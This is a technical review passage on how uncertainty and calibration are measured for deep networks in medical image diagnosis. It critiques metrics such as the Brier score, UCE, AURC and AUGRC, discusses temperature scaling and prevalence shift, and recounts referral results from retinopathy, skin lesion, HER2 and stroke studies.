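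Here pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gives class k for image i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no finding, clinical papers usually count only the probability of disease, which halves the Brier score. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* does this. The table uses this version. Lower is better for both.

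| Probability given to the correct answer | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1 for a single image, while the NLL grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A few mislabelled images can therefore dominate the NLL.

Both scores are lowest on average when the model reports the true probability. If 70% of patients with a certain kind of film have the disease, reporting 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.21, and reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. But both scores depend on calibration and on how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without it, and Jaeger and colleagues consider them a poor choice for a study that needs to measure only one of the two. They also require class probabilities, so they cannot be used to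 evaluate an uncertainty measure such as mutual information.

A low Brier score can mean very little when a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have it, a program that gives everyone a probability of 0.02 without using the image scores 0.0196 and has an ECE of zero. A Brier score is informative only when compared with the score of such a constant prediction.

### Calibration slope and intercept

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call calibration "the Achilles heel of predictive analytics". Medical statisticians usually check it in risk models with a plot that resembles a reliability diagram but shows the predicted probability of disease instead of the confidence in the chosen answer. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, for example, divides patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compares each group's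 average prediction with the share of its patients who had the outcome.

Statisticians then fit a line on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{disease})}{1 - P(\text{disease})} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}$$

where p̂ is the model's prediction, α is the calibration intercept and β is the calibration slope. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. As *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* explains, low risks are then too low and high risks too high. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted 0.9 corresponds to a real risk of 0.75, and a predicted 0.1 to a real risk of 0.25. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means that the predictions are too high for everyone, and a positive one that they are too low.

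A model can have a calibration slope of 1 and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that triples every patient's odds of disease has a slope of exactly 1, but it predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose real risk is 25%. In a 2018 abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Stevens and Poppe note that the slope doesn't necessarily measure calibration. They found that 30 of 40 recent papers using the slope had interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

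The calibration intercept and slope are more useful together. *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification* classifies herniated discs in the lower back and reports an intercept of 0.999 and a slope of 0.752. A predicted probability of 0.5 therefore corresponded to an actual probability of about 0.73. The Brier score was 0.218, slightly worse than the 0.192 from always predicting 0.741, the proportion of discs with the type of herniation in question.

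Researchers who calculate the intercept can still misread it. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, which uses clinical data and no images, reports an intercept of −1.83 and a slope of 0.56 and concludes that the model underestimated the risk. By the formula, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a real risk of about 14%, so the model overestimated it. The reported ECE of 0.341 also fits overestimation, because only 23 of the 160 women tested had the condition. With so few cases, the estimate of the slope is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 1.09).

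### Why spread is not a probability of error

A clinician might mistake the spread of predictions from a network with randomly sampled weights for the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. In the earlier example, every run gave image A a probability of 0.5, while the runs for image B alternated between 0.95 and 0.05. The standard deviation is 0 for A and 0.45 for B, but both images have an average prediction of 0.5. If that average is calibrated, either answer will be wrong half the time for each. The spread also changes with the prior, the dropout rate and the temperature, and training does not tie it to how often the network is wrong.

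Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019), in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, tried to establish such a tie for entropy. They divide the predictive entropy of the dropout runs by its largest possible value, so that it lies between 0 and 1. They define uncertainty as perfectly calibrated if 20% of the images with a normalised entropy of 0.2 are wrong, and likewise for every other value. Their uncertainty calibration error (UCE) copies the formula for the ECE:

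$$\mathrm{UCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{err}(B_m) - \mathrm{uncert}(B_m)\big|$$

The bins now group images by normalised entropy. In each bin, err is the share of wrong answers and uncert is the average normalised entropy.

One reviewer of the 2020 paper objected that nobody had shown why entropy should equal an error rate, and simple cases suggest that it should not. Suppose a classifier for a yes-or-no finding is right on exactly 90% of films and always outputs a confidence of 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero, but its entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10, which gives a UCE of 0.37. In their reply to the reviewers, Laves and colleagues give the example of a model that always outputs 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. Its ECE is 0% and its UCE is 50%. They count this in favour of the UCE because it penalizes a useless model. But the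 model's probabilities are correct, and the UCE also penalizes useful models whose probabilities are accurate.

The mismatch between normalised entropy and error rate is smaller when there are many classes. With 100 classes and a confidence of 0.8, the normalised entropy lies between 0.11 and 0.31, depending on how the model distributes the remaining probability. A calibrated model's error rate of 0.20 falls inside that range. Most diagnostic tasks have only a few classes, so a low UCE is not a sensible target for them.

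### Temperature scaling for dropout networks

Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T, which softens the probabilities if it is above 1 and sharpens them if it is below 1. For example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without scaling, 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 with T = 2, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with T = 0.5. Developers keep the weights fixed and choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out images.

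For dropout networks, Laves and colleagues divide the scores in every run and then average:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{w_i}(x)}{T}\right)$$

where f is the network's raw scores for image x with the weights wᵢ of run i. The same formula works for any network with sampled weights.

One experiment tested a 101-layer network on photographs of 100 kinds of everyday object, with 25 dropout runs per image. Without scaling, dropout reduced the ECE from 29.6% to 24.6%. Scaling an ordinary network reduced it to 3.5%, and combining scaling with dropout reduced it to 1.9%. Most of the improvement came from the single number T, which adds almost no computation, so a study that credits a variational method with better calibration should also report results for a temperature-scaled ordinary network. On a task with ten classes, the dropout network's ECE fell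 from 8.4% to 0.5%, while its UCE fell only from 7.6% to 5.3%. One would expect this difference if the UCE penalizes calibrated models when there are few classes.

More flexible corrections can make calibration worse. In the 2020 paper, Laves and colleagues replaced the temperature T with a small extra network. On the task with 100 classes, this network overfit the 5,000 calibration images and raised the classwise ECE from 20.5% to 32.9%, while plain temperature scaling lowered it to 10.8%.

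Temperature scaling cannot change the diagnosis of an ordinary network, because dividing all the scores by the same number preserves their order. Averaging over several dropout runs removes this guarantee, although Laves and colleagues say that scaling doesn't affect accuracy for dropout networks either. For example, if three runs give a film disease probabilities of 0.998, 0.18 and 0.18, the average is 0.45 and the diagnosis is "absent". With a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.96, 0.32 and 0.32, the average rises to 0.53, and the diagnosis becomes "present". Such reversals should be rare because they need an average close to the cutoff, but a developer should measure accuracy again after scaling.

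### Ranking the mistakes

The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The diagnostic AUROC is calculated the same way but compares the scores of diseased and healthy patients. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.60. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the error-detection AUROC is 0.83. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for entropy, mutual information or any other score.

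Jaeger and colleagues note that error-detection AUROC ignores how many mistakes a classifier makes. A training method can therefore raise the AUROC while making the classifier worse, by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. They found a milder version of this problem with ConfidNet, an add-on network that learns to estimate the probability of the correct class. ConfidNet ranked mistakes better than Monte Carlo dropout on two sets of everyday photographs, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and scored better on a measure that counts both accuracy and the ranking of mistakes.

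Measures of this combined kind start from two quantities. If a system keeps only the predictions whose confidence is at least τ, then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{predictions kept}}{\text{all predictions}}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong predictions kept}}{\text{predictions kept}}$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images. A hospital refers the 200 most uncertain images to a radiologist, and 60 of the errors are among them. The classifier keeps the other 800 images, a coverage of 80%, and makes 40 errors on them, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Referring 200 images at random would have removed about 20 errors and left the rate at about 10%. A perfect uncertainty ranking would have removed all 100 errors.

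Repeating the calculation for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. A referral curve shows the same information by plotting accuracy on the remaining images against the share of images referred. Seven of the 22 studies in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* plotted curves of this kind, and in all seven, accuracy rose as the most uncertain images were removed from the test set. Any score that ranks errors better than chance will produce such a rise, so the useful comparison is with the curve for softmax confidence.

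Jaeger and colleagues recommended summarizing the risk-coverage curve by its area, the AURC, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later found this measure flawed because one or two very confident errors can decide the result. If a classifier makes one error in ten answers, the AURC is 0.29 when the error is its most confident answer and 0.19 when it is the second most confident. Moving the same error from fifth place to sixth changes the AURC only from 0.08 to 0.06.

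Their alternative divides the wrong predictions kept by all the predictions instead of by those kept. In the hospital example, this *generalized risk* is 40 / 1,000 = 4%, the chance that an arriving image gets a wrong answer that nobody reviews. Its average over all levels of coverage is the AUGRC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC})\cdot a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

where a is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC is its error-detection AUROC. Consider a classifier with an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.80, and another with 0.90 and 0.88. The less accurate one ranks its mistakes better, but its AUGRC is 0.016 against 0.011, so on average it lets more errors through.

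Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and on five of them the three best methods changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one comparison, the entropy of a dropout network scored better on AURC than a method that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking of mistakes. This happened because of a few confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Labels extracted from radiology reports also contain many errors, so AURC is risky for chest X-rays. A hospital that has already chosen a threshold needs the selective risk at that threshold more than it needs AURC or AUGRC.

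Many studies instead test whether a model gives higher uncertainty to images from outside its training data. Jaeger and colleagues object that this penalizes a model for confidence in an unusual image that it classifies correctly, but not for confidence in an ordinary image that it gets wrong. The test suits cases where a patient's disease is not among the diagnoses the model can give, because any answer will be wrong. It is less suited to images from a new scanner, which the model may classify correctly.

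Rounding error can also make new methods look better than they are. When a network is very confident, the computer may round several different softmax values to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. In one of Jaeger and colleagues' networks, the error-detection AUROC of softmax confidence was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit precision. A variational method that beats the 32-bit baseline may therefore be no better than softmax confidence computed at 64-bit precision.

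### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. If it changes, a calibrated model stops being calibrated, even if its images look exactly as before. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1 - \pi')}{\pi/(1 - \pi)}$$

Here π is the prevalence where the model is calibrated, π′ the prevalence in the new setting, p the model's probability and p′ the corrected probability. Suppose a model is calibrated in a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, and it gives an image a 0.5 probability of disease. In a screening programme where 1% have it, the corrected odds are 1 × 0.0101 / 0.4286 = 0.024, which is a probability of about 0.023, or one in 43. Without the correction, a doctor there would see a probability of 0.5.

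This calculation assumes that the disease looks the same on images from both places, and that healthy people's images do too. People in a screening programme often have earlier and fainter disease, and when they do, the model must be checked and corrected on local images.

Temperature scaling cannot correct for a change in prevalence. When a single network's scores for "present" and "absent" are equal, it gives a probability of 0.5, and dividing both scores by any temperature leaves that probability unchanged. The change in prevalence shifts every log-odds by the same amount, −3.75 in this example, which changes the calibration intercept but leaves the slope at 1. *Recalibration-in-the-large* corrects this by adjusting the intercept to the local frequency of the outcome. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* did this at two hospitals in Kenya for a model that sorts sick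 children by urgency and does not use images.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a change in prevalence undermines calibration, the threshold for calling an image positive and the performance scores. In one example, a classifier detects 80% of diseased patients and correctly labels 90% of healthy ones as negative. If half the patients are diseased, 40 of every 45 positive results are correct, but if only one in ten is diseased, the figure falls to 8 of every 17. The paper recommends estimating the prevalence at the new site before recalibrating the model, setting its threshold and choosing a performance score.

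Prevalence also affects error detection. In the same illustration, the classifier makes 15 errors per 100 patients when half are diseased, and 10 of them are missed diseases. When one in ten is diseased, it makes 11 errors per 100 patients, and only 2 are missed diseases. An uncertainty score that detects missed diseases well but false alarms poorly will therefore have a higher AUROC at the higher prevalence, although neither the score nor the classifier has changed.

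### Repairing a variational network

Xu and colleagues tried to improve the uncertainty estimates of mean-field networks both during and after training. Their work shows how much the assessment of these estimates can depend on the measure used. They start from the scheme in the first section, which sorts predictions into four states.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Desirable | Too cautious |
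| Inaccurate | Dangerous | Desirable, because it prompts a check |

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty (AvU) score is the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Earlier researchers trained networks to raise this score directly. Xu and colleagues object that it treats slightly and grossly overconfident mistakes as equally bad.

Their own method uses the relation between confidence and entropy. If a model with three classes has a confidence of 0.8, its entropy is 0.50 when one alternative gets all the remaining probability and 0.64 when the two alternatives share it equally (here with natural logarithms). Xu and colleagues set the lower limit as the target for confidences above 0.9 and the upper limit for the rest. The *boundary loss* then penalizes each training image according to its state:

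- An accurate prediction with a confidence above 0.9 pays for entropy above the lower limit.
- An accurate prediction with a confidence of 0.9 or less pays for the distance up to 0.9.
- An inaccurate prediction with a confidence above 0.9 pays for the distance down to 0.9.
- An inaccurate prediction with a confidence of 0.9 or less pays for entropy below the upper limit.

The boundary loss rescales each distance d to lie between 0 and 1 and sums −log(1 − d), which grows steeply as d approaches 1. The training objective adds this loss to the negative ELBO, with a weight chosen for each task. The trained distribution is then no longer the closest one to the Bayesian posterior, so its uncertainty comes partly from the boundary loss.

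After training, Xu and colleagues apply one temperature to high-confidence predictions, to sharpen them, and another to the remaining predictions, to soften them. Between confidences of 0.9 and 0.923, the choice of temperature depends on the entropy. They fit both temperatures on held-out images to minimize the boundary curve calibration error (BCCE), the average distance between a model's entropy and the target curve.

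The BCCE never uses the correct diagnoses, so a classifier that was always wrong could have a BCCE of zero. With only two classes, the upper and lower limits coincide, and the BCCE is zero for every classifier. It measures how closely a model follows the paper's curve rather than calibration in the ordinary sense.

The largest experiment used 56,542 chest radiographs labelled as pneumonia, COVID-19 or no finding, of which 8,483 formed the test set. Each image went through the network 80 times. The table shows the results before any temperature scaling. The entropy gap is the average entropy of wrong answers minus that of right ones.

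| Training method | Accuracy | AvU | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | 95% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Variational, trained to raise AvU | 84% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Variational, with boundary loss | 97% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The network with the boundary loss has the best score in every column. But a model that is certain about every prediction has an AvU equal to its accuracy, so this network would have scored 0.97 instead of 0.90 if all its predictions had been classed as certain. AvU is therefore a weak test of uncertainty for an accurate classifier.

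Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in their data. The pneumonia, COVID-19 and normal films came from different public collections, so the network may have learned to recognise the source of a film along with the disease. They present the results as evidence about uncertainty, not diagnosis. They also mixed in 8,500 films with five other findings, such as pneumothorax and emphysema. The final model's entropy separated these from the familiar films with an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.711 before the two temperatures were introduced and at most 0.65 for methods based on the network's internal features. These films came from the same collection as the normal ones, which may have made them harder to detect.

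The second task was grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. The dataset had 3,662 photographs, 367 of them in the test set. Accuracy was 81% with the boundary loss and 80% without it, a difference well within chance for so few images. When Xu and colleagues used only a quarter of the training data, the boundary loss raised accuracy from 70% to 76% and AvU from 0.68 to 0.76.

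Xu and colleagues did not use the entropy gap here, arguing that it is unreliable when data are scarce. Their average entropies show that the boundary loss narrowed the gap in all four versions of the task, for instance from 0.51 to 0.46 with the full data. This doesn't prove that error detection got worse, because the boundary loss lowered all the entropies and the gap depends on their scale. An error-detection AUROC would have settled the question, but they report one only for unfamiliar films. When the data were cut to a quarter, the average entropy of correct answers rose from 0.34 to 0.56 in the plain variational network but only from 0.19 to 0.26 with the boundary loss. They regard this stability as a strength, but it could also mean that the loss suppresses epistemic uncertainty, since a network that has seen fewer patients ought to be less certain.

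The third task was to sort 7,470 skin lesion images, 72% of them moles, into seven classes. The boundary loss raised accuracy from 81% to 85% and AvU from 0.79 to 0.84. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, rose from 64% to 66%. The rarest class had only eight test images.

The two temperatures did not change the reported accuracy in any task. Their effect on calibration depended on the measure, for example in networks trained with the boundary loss.

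| Task | ECE, before and after | UCE, before and after | BCCE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.56%, 1.00% | 7.08%, 6.34% | 1.44%, 0.79% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, full data | 8.62%, 8.55% | 5.47%, 4.92% | 7.37%, 7.22% |
| Skin lesions | 9.25%, 7.54% | 6.11%, 9.59% | 4.23%, 3.92% |

The BCCE fell each time, as expected, since the fitting minimizes it. The ECE nearly doubled for pneumonia, but an ordinary single temperature reduced it to 0.39%. Xu and colleagues reply, correctly, that the two temperatures serve a different purpose from the ECE, but a doctor who reads a probability needs it to match the observed frequency. They report no ECE for the plain variational networks, so their results don't show whether the boundary loss itself improved calibration. All the experiments used a single random seed.

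### What a diagnostic study should report

The 22 studies reviewed in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* reported many different measures. Two papers by the same group, one on mammograms and one on chest X-rays, had no measure in common, so their results could not be compared.

A study of a new uncertainty method should state how many patients and errors its test set contains, since both limit what it can show. It should report accuracy alongside any error-detection score and include an ordinary network with temperature scaling as a baseline. For calibration, it should show a reliability diagram with the number of images in each bin and a confidence interval for each summary statistic. The disc herniation study does much of this despite its small sample. It reports the size of each of its five groups and calculates a confidence band by resampling participants 2,000 times.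 Resampling patients instead of images matters when one patient contributes several images, because the predictions for those images tend to be right or wrong together.

A study should report the disease prevalence in its test set and separate results for each disease. If it recommends a threshold for referral, it should choose that threshold using different images from those it reports results on, and should count missed diseases and false alarms separately among the errors that remain after referral.

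| Clinical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do 80 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 80% have the disease? | Reliability diagram for that disease, with calibration slope and intercept |
| Are the probabilities better than quoting the prevalence to everyone? | Brier score or NLL, next to the score of a constant prediction |
| Are the model's mistakes among its least certain answers? | Error-detection AUROC, with accuracy |
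| Which of two systems lets fewer errors through, if nobody has chosen a threshold yet? | AUGRC |
| If a radiologist reads the 20% least certain films, how many errors remain in the rest? | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
| Will the model notice a disease that it was never trained on? | AUROC for separating such patients from familiar ones |
| Do the probabilities hold for our own patients? | Calibration intercept and slope on local images, at the local prevalence |

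## Tests on images from the same source as the training data

The simplest test of an uncertainty estimate needs only stored images that already have a diagnosis. Researchers train a network on most of the images and hold back the rest. They run the network on the held-back images, compare its predictions with the recorded diagnoses, and check whether the predictions with the highest uncertainty are wrong more often. The held-back images come from the same hospitals and cameras as the training images, so only the patients are new.

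A good result shows that a hospital could use the uncertainty to choose which images a doctor should check, at least when the images come from the same source as the training data. Most of these studies don't test whether the checking helps anyone, because no doctor reads the images that the network would refer.

The test also fails if its patients appear in the training data. One brain scan gives dozens of slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same, so a random split of slices puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), on brain tumours in MRI scans, warns that such splits can inflate accuracy enough to reverse a study's conclusions. Its remedy is to group images that look alike and keep each group on one side of the split.

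Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026), in *TrustNet*, trained a small network to find strokes in 2,023 CT slices from 94 patients. It was right on 96.5% of test slices when they split the collection by slice, and on 88.5% when they split it by patient. The two test sets differ in other ways too, so leakage between slices from the same patient may not explain the whole gap. Leakage probably makes uncertainty estimates look better as well, because a network tends to be more certain about slices that closely resemble its training data.

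### Retinopathy photographs and the first referral curves

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) reported an early large test in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from a public competition to detect diabetic retinopathy, and tested them on 53,576 more. About 73% of the photographs showed no retinopathy. One network was trained to detect any retinopathy, and another only moderate or worse disease.

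Both networks used Monte Carlo dropout, with 20% of the units switched off at random after every convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image). Each photograph went through the network 100 times, which took less than a fifth of a second. The average of the 100 outputs was the prediction, and their standard deviation was the uncertainty.

The network for detecting any retinopathy classified about 87% of the test photographs correctly. Setting aside the 20% with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. This cut the network's mistakes from roughly 7,000 to roughly 4,300 and left about 10,700 photographs for people to read. The diagnostic AUC also rose as more photographs were referred.

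| Photographs kept | AUC, any retinopathy | AUC, moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| 90% | 0.898 | 0.938 |
| 80% | 0.908 | 0.947 |
| 70% | 0.918 | 0.956 |

With so many test photographs, the confidence intervals are only about 0.007 wide, so chance does not explain the rise. To meet each of two British screening standards, the networks had to refer between 0% and 30% of the photographs, depending on the standard, the task and the network.

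Leibig and colleagues also found that the most uncertain predictions came mainly from photographs with the two grades on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased". Patients with one healthy and one diseased eye were overrepresented too, supplying nearly 20% of the referred photographs at one threshold and only about 8% of the others, although the network processed each eye separately. Borderline disease makes the image itself ambiguous, so much of the spread in predictions under dropout probably reflects aleatoric uncertainty, even though researchers usually interpret it as epistemic. Poor image quality may also explain some of the spread. Other researchers had judged about 10% of the competition's images ungradable, but Leibig and colleagues could not check how many of these were among the uncertain ones.

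Later work has questioned their comparison with an ordinary network more than any other part of the paper. They ran the network once with dropout switched off and used the entropy of its output as the uncertainty. For detecting any retinopathy, referring up to about 30% of photographs by this measure did worse than referring photographs at random. They concluded that disease detection needs Bayesian methods.

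Two details in the paper weaken that conclusion. The plain softmax output worked as an uncertainty measure in the original competition network, whose weights were the starting point for the new networks, so the failure may be specific to the retrained networks. The entropy of the averaged prediction also worked about as well as the standard deviation. Any benefit from dropout therefore seems to have come from averaging 100 runs, with little added by measuring how much they disagreed.

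### Retinal scans and skin lesions

*Uncertainty Quantification in Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Laves, Ihler and Ortmaier, 2019) used an 18-layer network to distinguish four retinal conditions in 84,484 optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. One version of the network switched off half the units before the last layer, and a second did so before every block of layers. A third replaced the last layer with two that output a mean and a variance, and sampled its answer from the normal distribution they define. This third version is a latent-variable model, with randomness in the output rather than the weights.

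Average uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in every version. It was 8.7 times as high with dropout before the last layer, 6.0 times with dropout throughout and 4.6 times in the latent-variable version. Classification improved little, if at all. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.96, 0.93 and 0.94 for these three versions.

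Comparing the average uncertainty of wrong and right answers can overstate how well uncertainty separates them. Suppose 90% of right answers have an uncertainty of zero and the rest have 0.1, while 80% of wrong answers have 0.1 and the rest have zero. The average is 8 times higher for wrong answers, but the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.85. The paper reports neither an error-detection AUROC nor results for the ordinary network's entropy, so it is unclear whether the random layers found more mistakes than a plain softmax output would have.

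Poduval and colleagues studied calibration on images of skin lesions. Their method, like the later one from Tang and colleagues, trains the network to output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities and penalises distance from a flat prior. They compared it with three alternatives on the same photographs, using a 50-layer network.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.38% | 7.73% |
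| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.32% | 6.39% |
| Deep ensemble | 85.21% | 3.12% |
| Dirichlet output with flat prior | 84.84% | 1.17% |

Dropout gave the best accuracy but only a small gain in calibration, while the Dirichlet method was the best calibrated and needed one run per image. Poduval and colleagues did not compare these methods to an ordinary network with temperature scaling. As the previous section showed, a single fitted temperature can account for most of a calibration gain, so the 1.17% can't be credited to the variational objective without that comparison. They also didn't test error detection on the lesions. Their test on unfamiliar inputs used random noise instead of photographs, which is about the easiest such test.

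*Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* also reports that averaging dropout runs improved accuracy by 1.39%, 1.92% and 2.24% for three standard networks. The best of these networks improved most on basal cell carcinoma (6.1%) and benign keratosis (4.7%), but did not improve significantly on melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers.

Mean-field inference was less accurate than dropout in *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches*, which started from one trained 121-layer network and two public collections of photographs. The dropout version reached 97.68% accuracy and the mean-field version 94.23%. Mean-field inference gives a standard deviation for every weight, but the resulting model may make fewer correct diagnoses.

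### Partly variational networks

Abboud and colleagues tested whether a network needs randomness in all its layers. They made the first layer, the last layer, or both variational. They either trained the network from scratch, converted a trained network and froze the other layers, or converted it and let the other layers adjust, which gave nine variants. They compared these with an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks, a network with every weight variational, and a "sparse" network with a small selected share of variational weights. They left out Monte Carlo dropout, the most widely used method, because earlier studies had found it overconfident.

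The classification tests used two public collections, DermaMNIST (7,007 skin lesion photographs for training and 2,005 for testing) and ChestMNIST (78,468 chest radiographs for training and 22,433 for testing). Abboud and colleagues trained every model with five random seeds, drew five samples of the weights per image, and reported the median with a 95% interval. They also made altered copies of the test images to imitate differences between scanners and clinics. The seven kinds of alteration, each applied at five strengths, included noise, two kinds of blur, changes in brightness and contrast, and slight warping. The paper describes this step only for its two lesion-outlining collections, but its charts show scores on altered images for all four collections.

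The models had nearly the same accuracy, 0.735 ± 0.007 on the skin photographs and 0.947 ± 0.001 on the radiographs. The radiograph accuracy is not very informative, because only about 5% of the labels in that collection are positive. If accuracy counts each finding separately, as seems likely from its value, a program that always answered "absent" would do as well.

The models differed more on other measures, and their ranking depended on the measure. On the skin photographs, the ordinary network, the ensemble and the networks with a converted last layer had the best negative log-likelihood. The fully variational network and two converted networks with their other layers frozen, one with a variational first layer and one with variational first and last layers, detected errors best on both original and altered photographs. On the larger radiograph collection, the sparse network and two frozen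 conversions, one with only the last layer variational and one with both, performed best overall. The fully variational network did well on altered images, but the researchers say it does not scale well to large collections.

Abboud and colleagues measured error detection with the AUPR, not the AUROC. They sorted the images from most to least uncertain and calculated, at each point in the list, what share of the images so far were misclassified and what share of all misclassified images had appeared. The AUPR is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. A random ordering has an AUPR equal to the error rate, which is about 0.27 on the skin photographs. Altering the images causes more mistakes, which raises this baseline, so a network can have a higher AUPR on blurred images than on sharp ones without ranking its mistakes any better.

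The same effect may have influenced the tests on outlining skin lesions. The fully variational network detected its failures best but drew the worst outlines, with an overlap of 0.76 against about 0.84 for every other model. Jaeger and colleagues warned that a model can score higher on failure detection because it makes more mistakes to find. This objection applies much less to the classifiers, whose accuracy was nearly equal.

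The classification results are the best evidence in this group for variational layers over plain softmax, because the comparison included the ordinary network's entropy and used five seeds per model. The evidence is still partial, because AUPR does not measure how many errors would remain after referral in a hospital, and the best variants differed between the two collections. Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, also study which weights to make random, but judge the choice by how well the network's predictions combine with human ones.

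### Referral in recent studies

Several studies from 2026 use dropout to set cases aside, and their results are easier to judge as counts than as percentages. In *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a lensless microscope for under $1,000, not counting the laser and a laptop. The system scores breast cancer tissue as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ for HER2, a protein that some tumours overproduce and that certain drugs target. They trained it on 1,273 tissue samples from 680 patients and tested it on 412 samples from 245 other patients.

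An ensemble of five networks predicted the correct score for 80.8% of samples. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers ran each sample 256 times with dropout silencing 70% of the units. They divided the network's confidence without dropout by the standard deviation of its confidence across the runs, and rejected samples for which this ratio fell below a cutoff. They set the cutoffs on separate validation samples, and these differed by score, from 11.6 for 2+ to 21.2 for 3+. Accuracy on the remaining samples was 84.9%.

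In *Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification*, Ali, Sallow and Hassan combined two networks with dropout and temperature scaling to sort ultrasound images into three classes. Accuracy was 93.16% on 117 test images and 97.26% on the 73 that passed their confidence and entropy thresholds. Inamdar and colleagues ran each CT slice through their model 20 times and flagged those with above-average entropy, which raised accuracy on new patients from 88.5% to 94.67%.

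The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the three papers. The last column gives the number of mistakes that referring the same number of images at random would catch on average.

| Study | Test images | Mistakes | Referred | Mistakes among the referred | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2 scoring | 412 | 79 | 48 | 24 | 9 |
| Breast ultrasound | 117 | 8 | 44 | 6 | 3 |
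| Stroke, new patients | 297 | 34 | 34 | 20 | 4 |

All three beat random referral, but none removes most of the risk without many referrals. In the HER2 study, the model had misclassified half the referred samples, but 55 of its 79 mistakes were not referred. Looser cutoffs referred only 12 correct samples and caught 16 mistakes.

The ultrasound study's test set is too small to support firm conclusions about referral. Accuracy rises by about four percentage points when the system refers 44 of the 117 images, because the number of mistakes falls from eight to two. The system had classified the other 38 referred images correctly. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 13% before referral and from about 0.3% to 10% after it. Choosing 44 images at random would catch six or more of the eight mistakes about 3% of the time, so the ranking is probably better than chance. But eight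 mistakes are too few to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one. An error-detection AUROC of 0.80, for example, would have an interval of about 0.6 to 1. A rival method that caught five mistakes instead of six would have had an accuracy of 95.9% on the remaining 73 images, but a difference of one image would not show which method was better.

This public ultrasound collection adds to the doubt because it contains duplicate images and inconsistent annotations of the same patients. The duplicates mean that near-copies can end up in both the training and test sets.

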